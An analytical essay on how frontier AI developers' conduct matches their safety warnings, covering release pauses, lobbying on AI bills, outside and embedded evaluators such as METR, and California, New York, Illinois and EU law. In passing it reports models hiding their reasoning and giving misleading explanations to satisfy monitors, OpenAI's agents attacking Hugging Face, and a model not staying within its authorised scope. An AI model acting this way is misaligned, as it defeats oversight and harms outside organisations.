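Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects such as alignment. It is also building computing systems that should make its model weights harder to steal, according to Eadicicco. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half of its lead.

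The pause on releases may restrain Anthropic less than the word "pause" suggests. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month, so the pause apparently still allows it to sell some updated versions of its best models. Amodei nevertheless describes the delays as costly.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company was listed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence against the prediction that a company's backers will not tolerate safety measures that reduce their returns, because a share price on one day reflects many things and investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost the company little. Their reaction would be a better test if Anthropic extended the delay after losing customers to a rival.

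Employees appear to be more worried than investors. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, according to an Axios report cited by Business Standard. Sources told Axios that some of these models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some researchers favor restricting access to the strongest systems, and others question whether to train more capable ones before safety methods improve. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not show how many people share these views. But the concern about hidden reasoning matches what OpenAI had published about Astra. Restricting access would not address that concern, because the model would still be running inside the company.

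Google did not join the pause. It had announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, at first with restricted access, and it kept releasing Gemini 4 models while Anthropic held back. Anthropic's restraint now puts it at a commercial disadvantage, since a competitor is selling new models. Nothing suggests that Google shortened its tests or brought a release forward because Anthropic had slowed down, so this is not yet evidence that one company's pause makes its rivals more reckless.

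### How much restraint there was

| Model | What the company had found | What it released, and to whom | Part played by outsiders | Source of the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Strong abilities in hacking and biology | Selected partners only | No reported power over the decision | Anthropic's choice |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The same class of model, which it judged safe for the public behind strong safeguards | The public from 9 June; offline from 12 June to 1 July | Government and private testers before launch; Amazon and the Commerce Department afterwards | Government order |
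| GPT-5.6 Sol (June and July) | Not rated Critical in cybersecurity | Vetted partners, then the public from 9 July | The US government asked for the restriction | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra (August and September) | Critical in cybersecurity | Broad rollout from 3 September; advanced cyber functions for a few testers | Outside testers attacked the safeguards | OpenAI's framework, and precautions after the Hugging Face incident |
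| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Nothing | No reported power over the decision | OpenAI's choice |
| Next frontier Claude model (November) | No particular incident; it wanted better security and alignment | Nothing; pretraining postponed to January | No reported power over the decision | Anthropic's choice |

In these cases, companies restrained themselves more than the harshest critics of voluntary restraint predicted. A company that cared only about revenue would have taken few of the steps they took. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and postponed a training run, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, all without a known order to do so. OpenAI also gave Astra the highest rating on its scale, although a lower one would have saved it trouble.

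The restraint was brief, however. The public got a version of Mythos after about two months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, and the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months after shelving that model. The safeguards may have been ready each time, but the developer was the one who said so, except in the case of Fable 5, when the government intervened on evidence that Anthropic could plausibly call trivial.

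No company has yet held back a finished and profitable model for months while a rival sold an equivalent one, which is the hardest test. By Anthropic's own account, no other model matched Mythos at hacking when it restricted Mythos, and Astra's delay was too short. The hold that Anthropic announced in November comes closest, since OpenAI and Google are both selling new models. It will count for more if the safeguards are still not good enough on the January date and Anthropic continues the hold.

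The companies' record on internal deployment is worse. Both had warned for years that a capable model might act against its makers' intentions, and OpenAI had a written rule about that danger inside its own laboratories. Yet OpenAI began monitoring all runs in which its models used tools only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it had to stop training again two months later. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran those tests, and OpenAI's release policy could not have protected it.

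## Whether lobbying matched the warnings

A developer that believes its own warnings should want laws that restrain both it and its rivals. Several companies have warned of catastrophe and then lobbied against bills meant to prevent one. They may have had good objections to those bills or not have meant the warnings.

### Three explanations

The developers say that they believe the warnings but that competition prevents them from acting alone. A company in that position should support rules that bind every developer, even costly ones. It could still oppose a badly drafted bill, or prefer one federal law to many state laws.

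The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have long argued that developers' warnings are hype. On this view, saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying, and talk of future superintelligence distracts from the harm that AI companies do now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the second point in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. She says the discussion has returned to existential risk although armed forces already use AI to kill people. If the warnings are marketing, we would expect companies to welcome regulation in general terms but resist any bill that would cost them much.

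David Sacks makes a different charge, regulatory capture, which is that the companies do want regulation, but as a burden on smaller rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Arthur Mensch also thinks that large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that lock out competitors. Mensch runs one of those competitors, the French developer Mistral. If he and Sacks are right, the richest developers should favour expensive rules with few exemptions for small companies.

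A company can believe a warning and also profit from it. Its position on a bill is still better evidence of its views than a speech, because the bill may become law.

### The European Union's AI Act

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. The article draws on documents about the company's early lobbying that the European Commission released to Time magazine. Some drafts of the AI Act would have treated general-purpose systems as "high risk", which brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also wanted officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work.

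The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision, but gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI told Time that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the separate category for these models. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now interpreted the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models.

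OpenAI's paper is weak evidence of whether the company's later warnings were sincere. OpenAI wrote it eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, about a model far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Among other things, OpenAI asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. Altman's remarks in May 2023 are harder to reconcile with his warnings. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, in the same month that he endorsed a licensing agency in Washington. He soon withdrew the threat.

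### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol, much like the safety frameworks that 16 companies had just promised in Seoul, and to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued a developer before any harm occurred, and a new agency would have issued guidance.

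On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the state assembly that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it refused to support the bill without major changes. It wanted each company to decide the contents of its own protocol. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop the new agency, limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, and allow companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

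Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which practices worked. Its own framework had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product, and a state agency might have made poor methods compulsory. That is a fair objection to detailed rules, but liability does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than it owns. The amendments would have left most safety decisions to the developer until the danger was imminent or the harm had happened.

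The legislature accepted many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". In June 2026, nearly two years later, Amodei called for an agency that could block dangerous models. So his change of position at least followed a course the company had described in advance.

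OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated the same day. It argued that frontier AI was a national security matter for the federal government, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly, since OpenAI did object to enforcement by the state's attorney general and a new state board. But it did not argue against any of the required safeguards.

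In its letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported, which it said would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to research resources, and train workers. None of these measures would have required OpenAI to do anything before a release. If Newsom had followed its advice, the company would have remained under its voluntary commitments until Congress passed something stronger. Two days after OpenAI's letter, the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) warned him that the companies racing to build AGI might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks.

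Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that the bill imposed "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and made unrealistic demands on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. GovTech reports that Meta also thought it unfair to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good reason should accept the consequences. Because Meta publishes its models' weights, it has less control over misuse than its rivals do, which makes liability a heavier burden for Meta but also increases the danger.

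Google opposed the bill too, arguing that it would burden developers and fragment regulation. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their long letters about the bill's whistleblower protections. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, wanted a veto. Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it over concerns that it was too broad.

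The lobbying over SB 1047 is also good evidence against the capture theory. Google and Meta could have afforded to comply more easily than almost any other company, but they opposed the bill. Anthropic noted approvingly that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies, and it proposed a further exemption. A company that adapted someone else's model would be covered only if it spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original training cost, whichever was greater. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would hardly have asked for this. More than 130 start-up founders still feared that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters. They may have been right about the wording, but that does not show that any large company wanted the bill in order to hurt them.

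### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That year OpenAI and Meta argued that federal rules should override state ones, and Google warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Anthropic opposed the attempt to override the states.

The House ban would have removed the state rules without putting a federal safety law in their place. It would not have created the single federal standard that a company worried about catastrophe could reasonably prefer because it would be easier to follow than fifty state laws. By then Altman, who had endorsed a licensing agency in 2023, was also less keen on federal control, and he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

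Wiener tried again in California with SB 53, which his Senate office described as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A company that already kept those commitments had little to lose from the bill, so opposition to it is more revealing than opposition to SB 1047.

The legislature also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, and instead only had to give the state confidential summaries. Whoever asked for that last change, it meant the public did not get the kind of information that mattered most in 2026, when models that companies were still testing broke into other organisations' systems.

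Anthropic supported SB 53. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed it, arguing that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. GovTech counts Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, but the Future of Life Institute's table records no public stance for either. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in 2025, urging California to "harmonize" with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. After he signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI seems to have resisted new state duties without formally opposing the bill, and then accepted the law.

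### OpenAI's change of course

The industry split differently in 2026 over Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it. OpenAI had spent two years arguing against separate state rules for frontier models, but now described the bill as a step towards a common baseline among states. The institute's reviewers accused OpenAI of backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month.

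In September OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules. By the end of the month, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that the most powerful models needed regulation and independent tests before release.

| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2022–23) | No recorded position | Sought lighter duties | Sought lighter duties | Sought lighter duties | No public position |
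| SB 1047, California (2024) | Asked for changes, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| Federal override of state laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Wanted federal leadership | Supported | No public position |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported | Did not endorse; accounts conflict | Industry group opposed | Accounts conflict | No public position |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | No recorded position | No recorded position | Industry groups opposed | Industry groups opposed | No public position |
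| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Supported | Supported | Industry group opposed | Industry group opposed | No public position |

OpenAI's change may reflect what it learned in 2026, when its own agents attacked Hugging Face. But the expected cost to a company of supporting a law depends on how much its support raises the chance of passage. Suppose a law would cost a developer $1 billion. An endorsement that raises the chance of passage from 2% to 3% has an expected cost of $10 million, while a letter to an undecided governor that raises it from 40% to 50% has an expected cost of $100 million. Trump had rejected new AI rules and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", so a call for federal law in September 2026 was closer to the first case. Anthropic's 2024 letter to Newsom was closer to the second, which makes it better evidence of sincerity despite its hedging.

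### Political money

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found the political committee Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee had raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and spent almost $16 million on candidates by May 2026. It backs candidates of both parties who want a national framework for AI. It also campaigns against regulation it considers burdensome, including safety tests before release and liability requirements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any such committee.

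Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much, but from several donors, and Public First Action may also have other donors.

Lehane's distinction between a company and its president matters, since Brockman may spend his own money as he likes, but it does not remove the conflict in Brockman's position. In November 2026 he and Altman proposed that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce this without the kind of testing his committee campaigns against.

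### The charge that rhetoric outpaces conduct

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its 2026 index that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public warnings with Google's political conduct, which one called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions and its connection to Leading the Future. They also saw a gap between Musk's statements and xAI's silence on most bills.

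The evidence for this finding is weaker than the wording suggests. Many of the positions attributed to Google and Meta come from trade associations, which do not always speak for every member. The index also contradicts itself on SB 53. Its summary lists OpenAI as opposing the bill, but its table records no public stance. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored that bill. The institute also collected its evidence before OpenAI called for national rules in September. Still, the letters on SB 1047 independently confirm that OpenAI opposed that bill, and Google's opposition to it is undisputed.

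### Which explanation fits each company

Meta's opposition to safety bills has been consistent with its public statements for most of this period, because its leaders mostly played down the risk of extinction. This may be changing, because Meta has put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since it reorganised its leadership in 2025, but its trade association still opposed the Illinois bill.

At Google, Hassabis, the head of AI research, gave the warnings, while the parent company and its trade groups did the lobbying. He may have been more worried than the people who set company policy, or the company may have liked having a worried scientist as its public face. The lobbying positions on bills can't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against regulatory capture.

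Musk warned about AI in 2014, years before he founded xAI, and he posted in support of a bill that would have applied to large developers like his company. This suggests he was sincere, but a single post is weak evidence, and xAI has taken no public position on any of the later bills.

OpenAI is the hardest to judge. Until 2026 it supported regulation in principle but resisted specific proposals, as the marketing explanation predicts. But Altman publicly expressed fear of machine intelligence in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, and he softened his warnings in 2025, although the company still needed investors. Someone using fear to sell a product would have had little reason to soften the warnings. OpenAI may also have preferred federal rules, as it said, though it named no federal bill that would have bound it. A better test would be how it responds to a federal bill that has a real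 chance of passing and would let officials block one of its models.

Anthropic's record best fits sincere belief in its warnings. It came to support SB 1047 while its main rivals opposed the bill, backed two later state laws, resisted the attempt to override the states, and funded a campaign for regulation. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years. But Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that burdens it least. SB 53, one of the two state laws, mostly required what the company already did, and its own draft federal bill would let the government block a model only in extreme cases.

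Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave it another reason to appear more cautious than its competitors in a dangerous industry. The Associated Press reports that experts and analysts saw the warnings from both Anthropic and OpenAI partly as a bid for public favour before such listings. The listing cannot explain Anthropic's letters of 2024, but it makes the company's more recent statements harder to interpret. A law that allowed officials to block its models could reduce the value of its shares, but investors had little reason to worry while Trump opposed any such law. If Congress came close to passing one, Anthropic would have to decide whether to support a law that could cost its shareholders money.

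## What outsiders can check and the law can enforce

Congress has passed no safety law for the most capable AI models. For now, the outside checks on a developer are evaluators, usually invited by the developer, and a few state, European and consumer-protection laws. Most of these laws enforce rules that the developer wrote.

### External testing

Governments, non-profits and private firms test frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute often get access to a model before its release. METR measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' arguments that a risk is low. SecureBio, another non-profit, works on biological threats, and security firms such as Irregular test models' hacking abilities. The developer decides who can test a model, for how long and with what access, and even the government review that Trump ordered in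 June 2026 is voluntary.

Access has improved since METR's first tests. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined GPT-4 before its launch. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangers without testing the final version and doing its own further training of the model. Such training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. METR later piloted informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but still had no formal arrangement guaranteeing access.

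By October 2025 METR was also reviewing the reasoning behind a developer's conclusions. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, received written answers from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. This kind of review can catch a mistake that a test would miss, such as a confident conclusion drawn from a weak experiment.

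In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The review does not show that the model was dangerous, since an unsupported conclusion can still be true. But Anthropic was already selling the model when the review came out, and METR's findings did not oblige it to do anything.

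Publishing evaluation results earlier helps only a little if they still come out on the day of the release. METR posted a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day the model came out. Anthropic presumably had the results in time to act on them, but nobody else could dispute them before customers started using the model.

Evaluators who need a company's invitation also have a reason to be tactful. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI then redacted confidential information from their report, and the evaluators adjusted its structure,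 emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented.

METR and Redwood stand by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They said the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, when deciding what to write and redact, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Bank examiners don't have to worry about this, because a bank cannot refuse the next examination.

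None of these evaluators can force a developer to delay a release, though a developer may choose to wait for their results or change its plans because of them. When the Commerce Department forced the suspension of a frontier model, Claude Fable 5, in June, it had to use its powers over exports.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, which is closer to how banks are supervised. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that assessors needed "editorial independence".

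On 18 September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, a company could not punish an unwelcome report by ending the evaluator's contract.

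Despite the promise of editorial freedom, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

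Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

Developers have a legitimate reason to worry about revealing secrets. A description of the methods that made a model improve quickly would help a competitor, but it may also be the best evidence of how soon the model will become dangerous. A law could let a regulator decide whether to publish such information, but under voluntary arrangements the company has the advantage because it controls access.

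Anthropic reached an agreement with METR within days, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can criticise the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

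Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. It also separates the embedded team from METR's other researchers, who cannot see the team's work even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the six from asking most of their colleagues for a second opinion.

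Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, therefore started with less freedom to criticise it than METR, which accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates.

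METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Donations fund METR, but developers give it free access to their models.

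METR published its objection to the February risk report despite social ties, which rebuts part of this criticism. The point about authority is harder to rebut, because the announced terms don't oblige Anthropic to renew the arrangement after a damaging report or to delay a release if METR finds a serious problem.

Six people are also very few for the task. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the access but points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In November alone, Anthropic moved far more than six technical employees to safety and related projects.

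OpenAI had made less progress and by mid-October had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. After Amodei's November essay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that both companies had made an excellent commitment, but that neither was giving full employee-like access, because they had intellectual property to hide. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture supports his view. Even so, within five weeks of Amodei's promise, Anthropic had let in a team whose conclusions it could not veto, which is more than any of these companies had allowed before.

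### What METR found at Anthropic

The best example of what such access can produce is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The project began before the embedded team and is separate from it. Evaluators spent about 11 weeks studying internal data, including test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and interviewed employees.

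METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the reason and guessed that most of the increase came from using AI to improve AI. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to less clearly specified work.

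A doubling is part of one test for the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's central estimate is therefore close to the threshold, although its range extends well to either side and its baseline differs from the policy's. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

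Outsiders could not have established this from published documents, because Anthropic had not released some of the relevant models. METR corrected Anthropic's public account of a question on which the company's policy depends, but it could not make Anthropic apply that policy. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, but it is unclear whether METR's findings prompted this.

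Readers also have limited means of checking METR's conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what the missing evidence concerns.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Either reason could justify the same deletion, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business. The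 public must now trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

### What state laws require

A law can set a safety standard, make a company follow its own written standard, or require it to disclose information. The American state laws mostly do the last two.

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, protect their model weights and manage the risk from internal use, and then to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law forbids materially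 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, but a company can break the law by continuing past a point at which it promised in its framework to stop. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a company that promises only to consider its options faces much less legal risk.

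In most cases, developers must report an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the duty to report applies mainly when the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty may therefore not have covered some of the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026.

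New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. A developer will have 72 hours to report an incident and can face a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition, so the final Act, like California's law, enforces the developer's own framework.

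Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, which the other two states do not. This addresses a major weakness of the voluntary system, in which a company can avoid an audit by withdrawing its invitation to the auditor. However, the auditor still measures the company against the company's own rules.

### The European rules

The European Union comes closest to setting a standard of its own. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order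 a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Under the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, they decide this themselves. A signatory writes a framework, sets criteria in advance for the risks it would accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the remaining risks meet those criteria. It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, has independent evaluators test the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance with the Act in some other way.

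As in the United States, the company proposes the criteria, but the Commission can find them inadequate under the Act even if the company has published and followed them. California can generally object only when a company does not follow what it wrote. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is uncertain how strict it will be.

### Anthropic's two documents

Under SB 53, what California can enforce depends on which document a company presents as its framework. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to use instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner and says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. California can therefore require Anthropic to follow the weaker document, while the more detailed promises in the scaling policy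 remain voluntary. Gallagher fears that if the most safety-conscious developer uses the law in this way, the others will do the same. In his thezvi discussion of Amodei's proposals for legislation, Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's choice as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

When Anthropic published the compliance document in December 2025, it said the scaling policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice, even where that policy went beyond the law or differed from it. There is a good argument for keeping the two documents separate, because a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal would set easier goals, and its public policy might become as thin as its compliance document. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a way to make companies spell out how they manage catastrophic risk. The law achieves much less than its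 supporters intended if each company can put its specific commitments in a document the law does not cover.

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives reasons. Anthropic did both when it withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, so it could have withdrawn the pledge even if it had submitted its scaling policy under the law. In this respect, critics overstate what California lost. Using a document separate from the scaling policy matters more if the company leaves a promise in place and then breaks it.

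Even then, if Anthropic claimed to be following its scaling policy when it was not, California's attorney general could argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. This would be harder to prove than a breach of the framework, since the state would have to show that the statement was materially misleading and the company could plead good faith.

### The complaint against OpenAI

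The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how difficult SB 53 may be to enforce even when a company's framework contains a fairly specific rule. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model in February 2026 without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this, reading the rule more narrowly.

Under SB 53, a court could decide whether OpenAI's reading of its own rule was acceptable. Before the law, this would have been an argument about the company's credibility. Gallagher also points to a problem in the document OpenAI published with the model. Its introduction refers to "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. The attorney general could call the introduction misleading. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed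 the shortfall in the same document, which would make an intention to deceive less likely.

Ten months after the release, there is no public record of a ruling, penalty or lawsuit by the attorney general over the complaint. This leaves other companies without guidance on how to read an ambiguous framework. It does not mean OpenAI has been cleared, since investigators do not always announce their work. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. If a court settled it afterwards, OpenAI would already have earned revenue from the model and could have rewritten the disputed rule.

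### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act on promises that no AI law covers. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it regards statements as deceptive if they are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. The FTC's authority could cover a voluntary commitment such as Anthropic's scaling policy, which California does not enforce directly.

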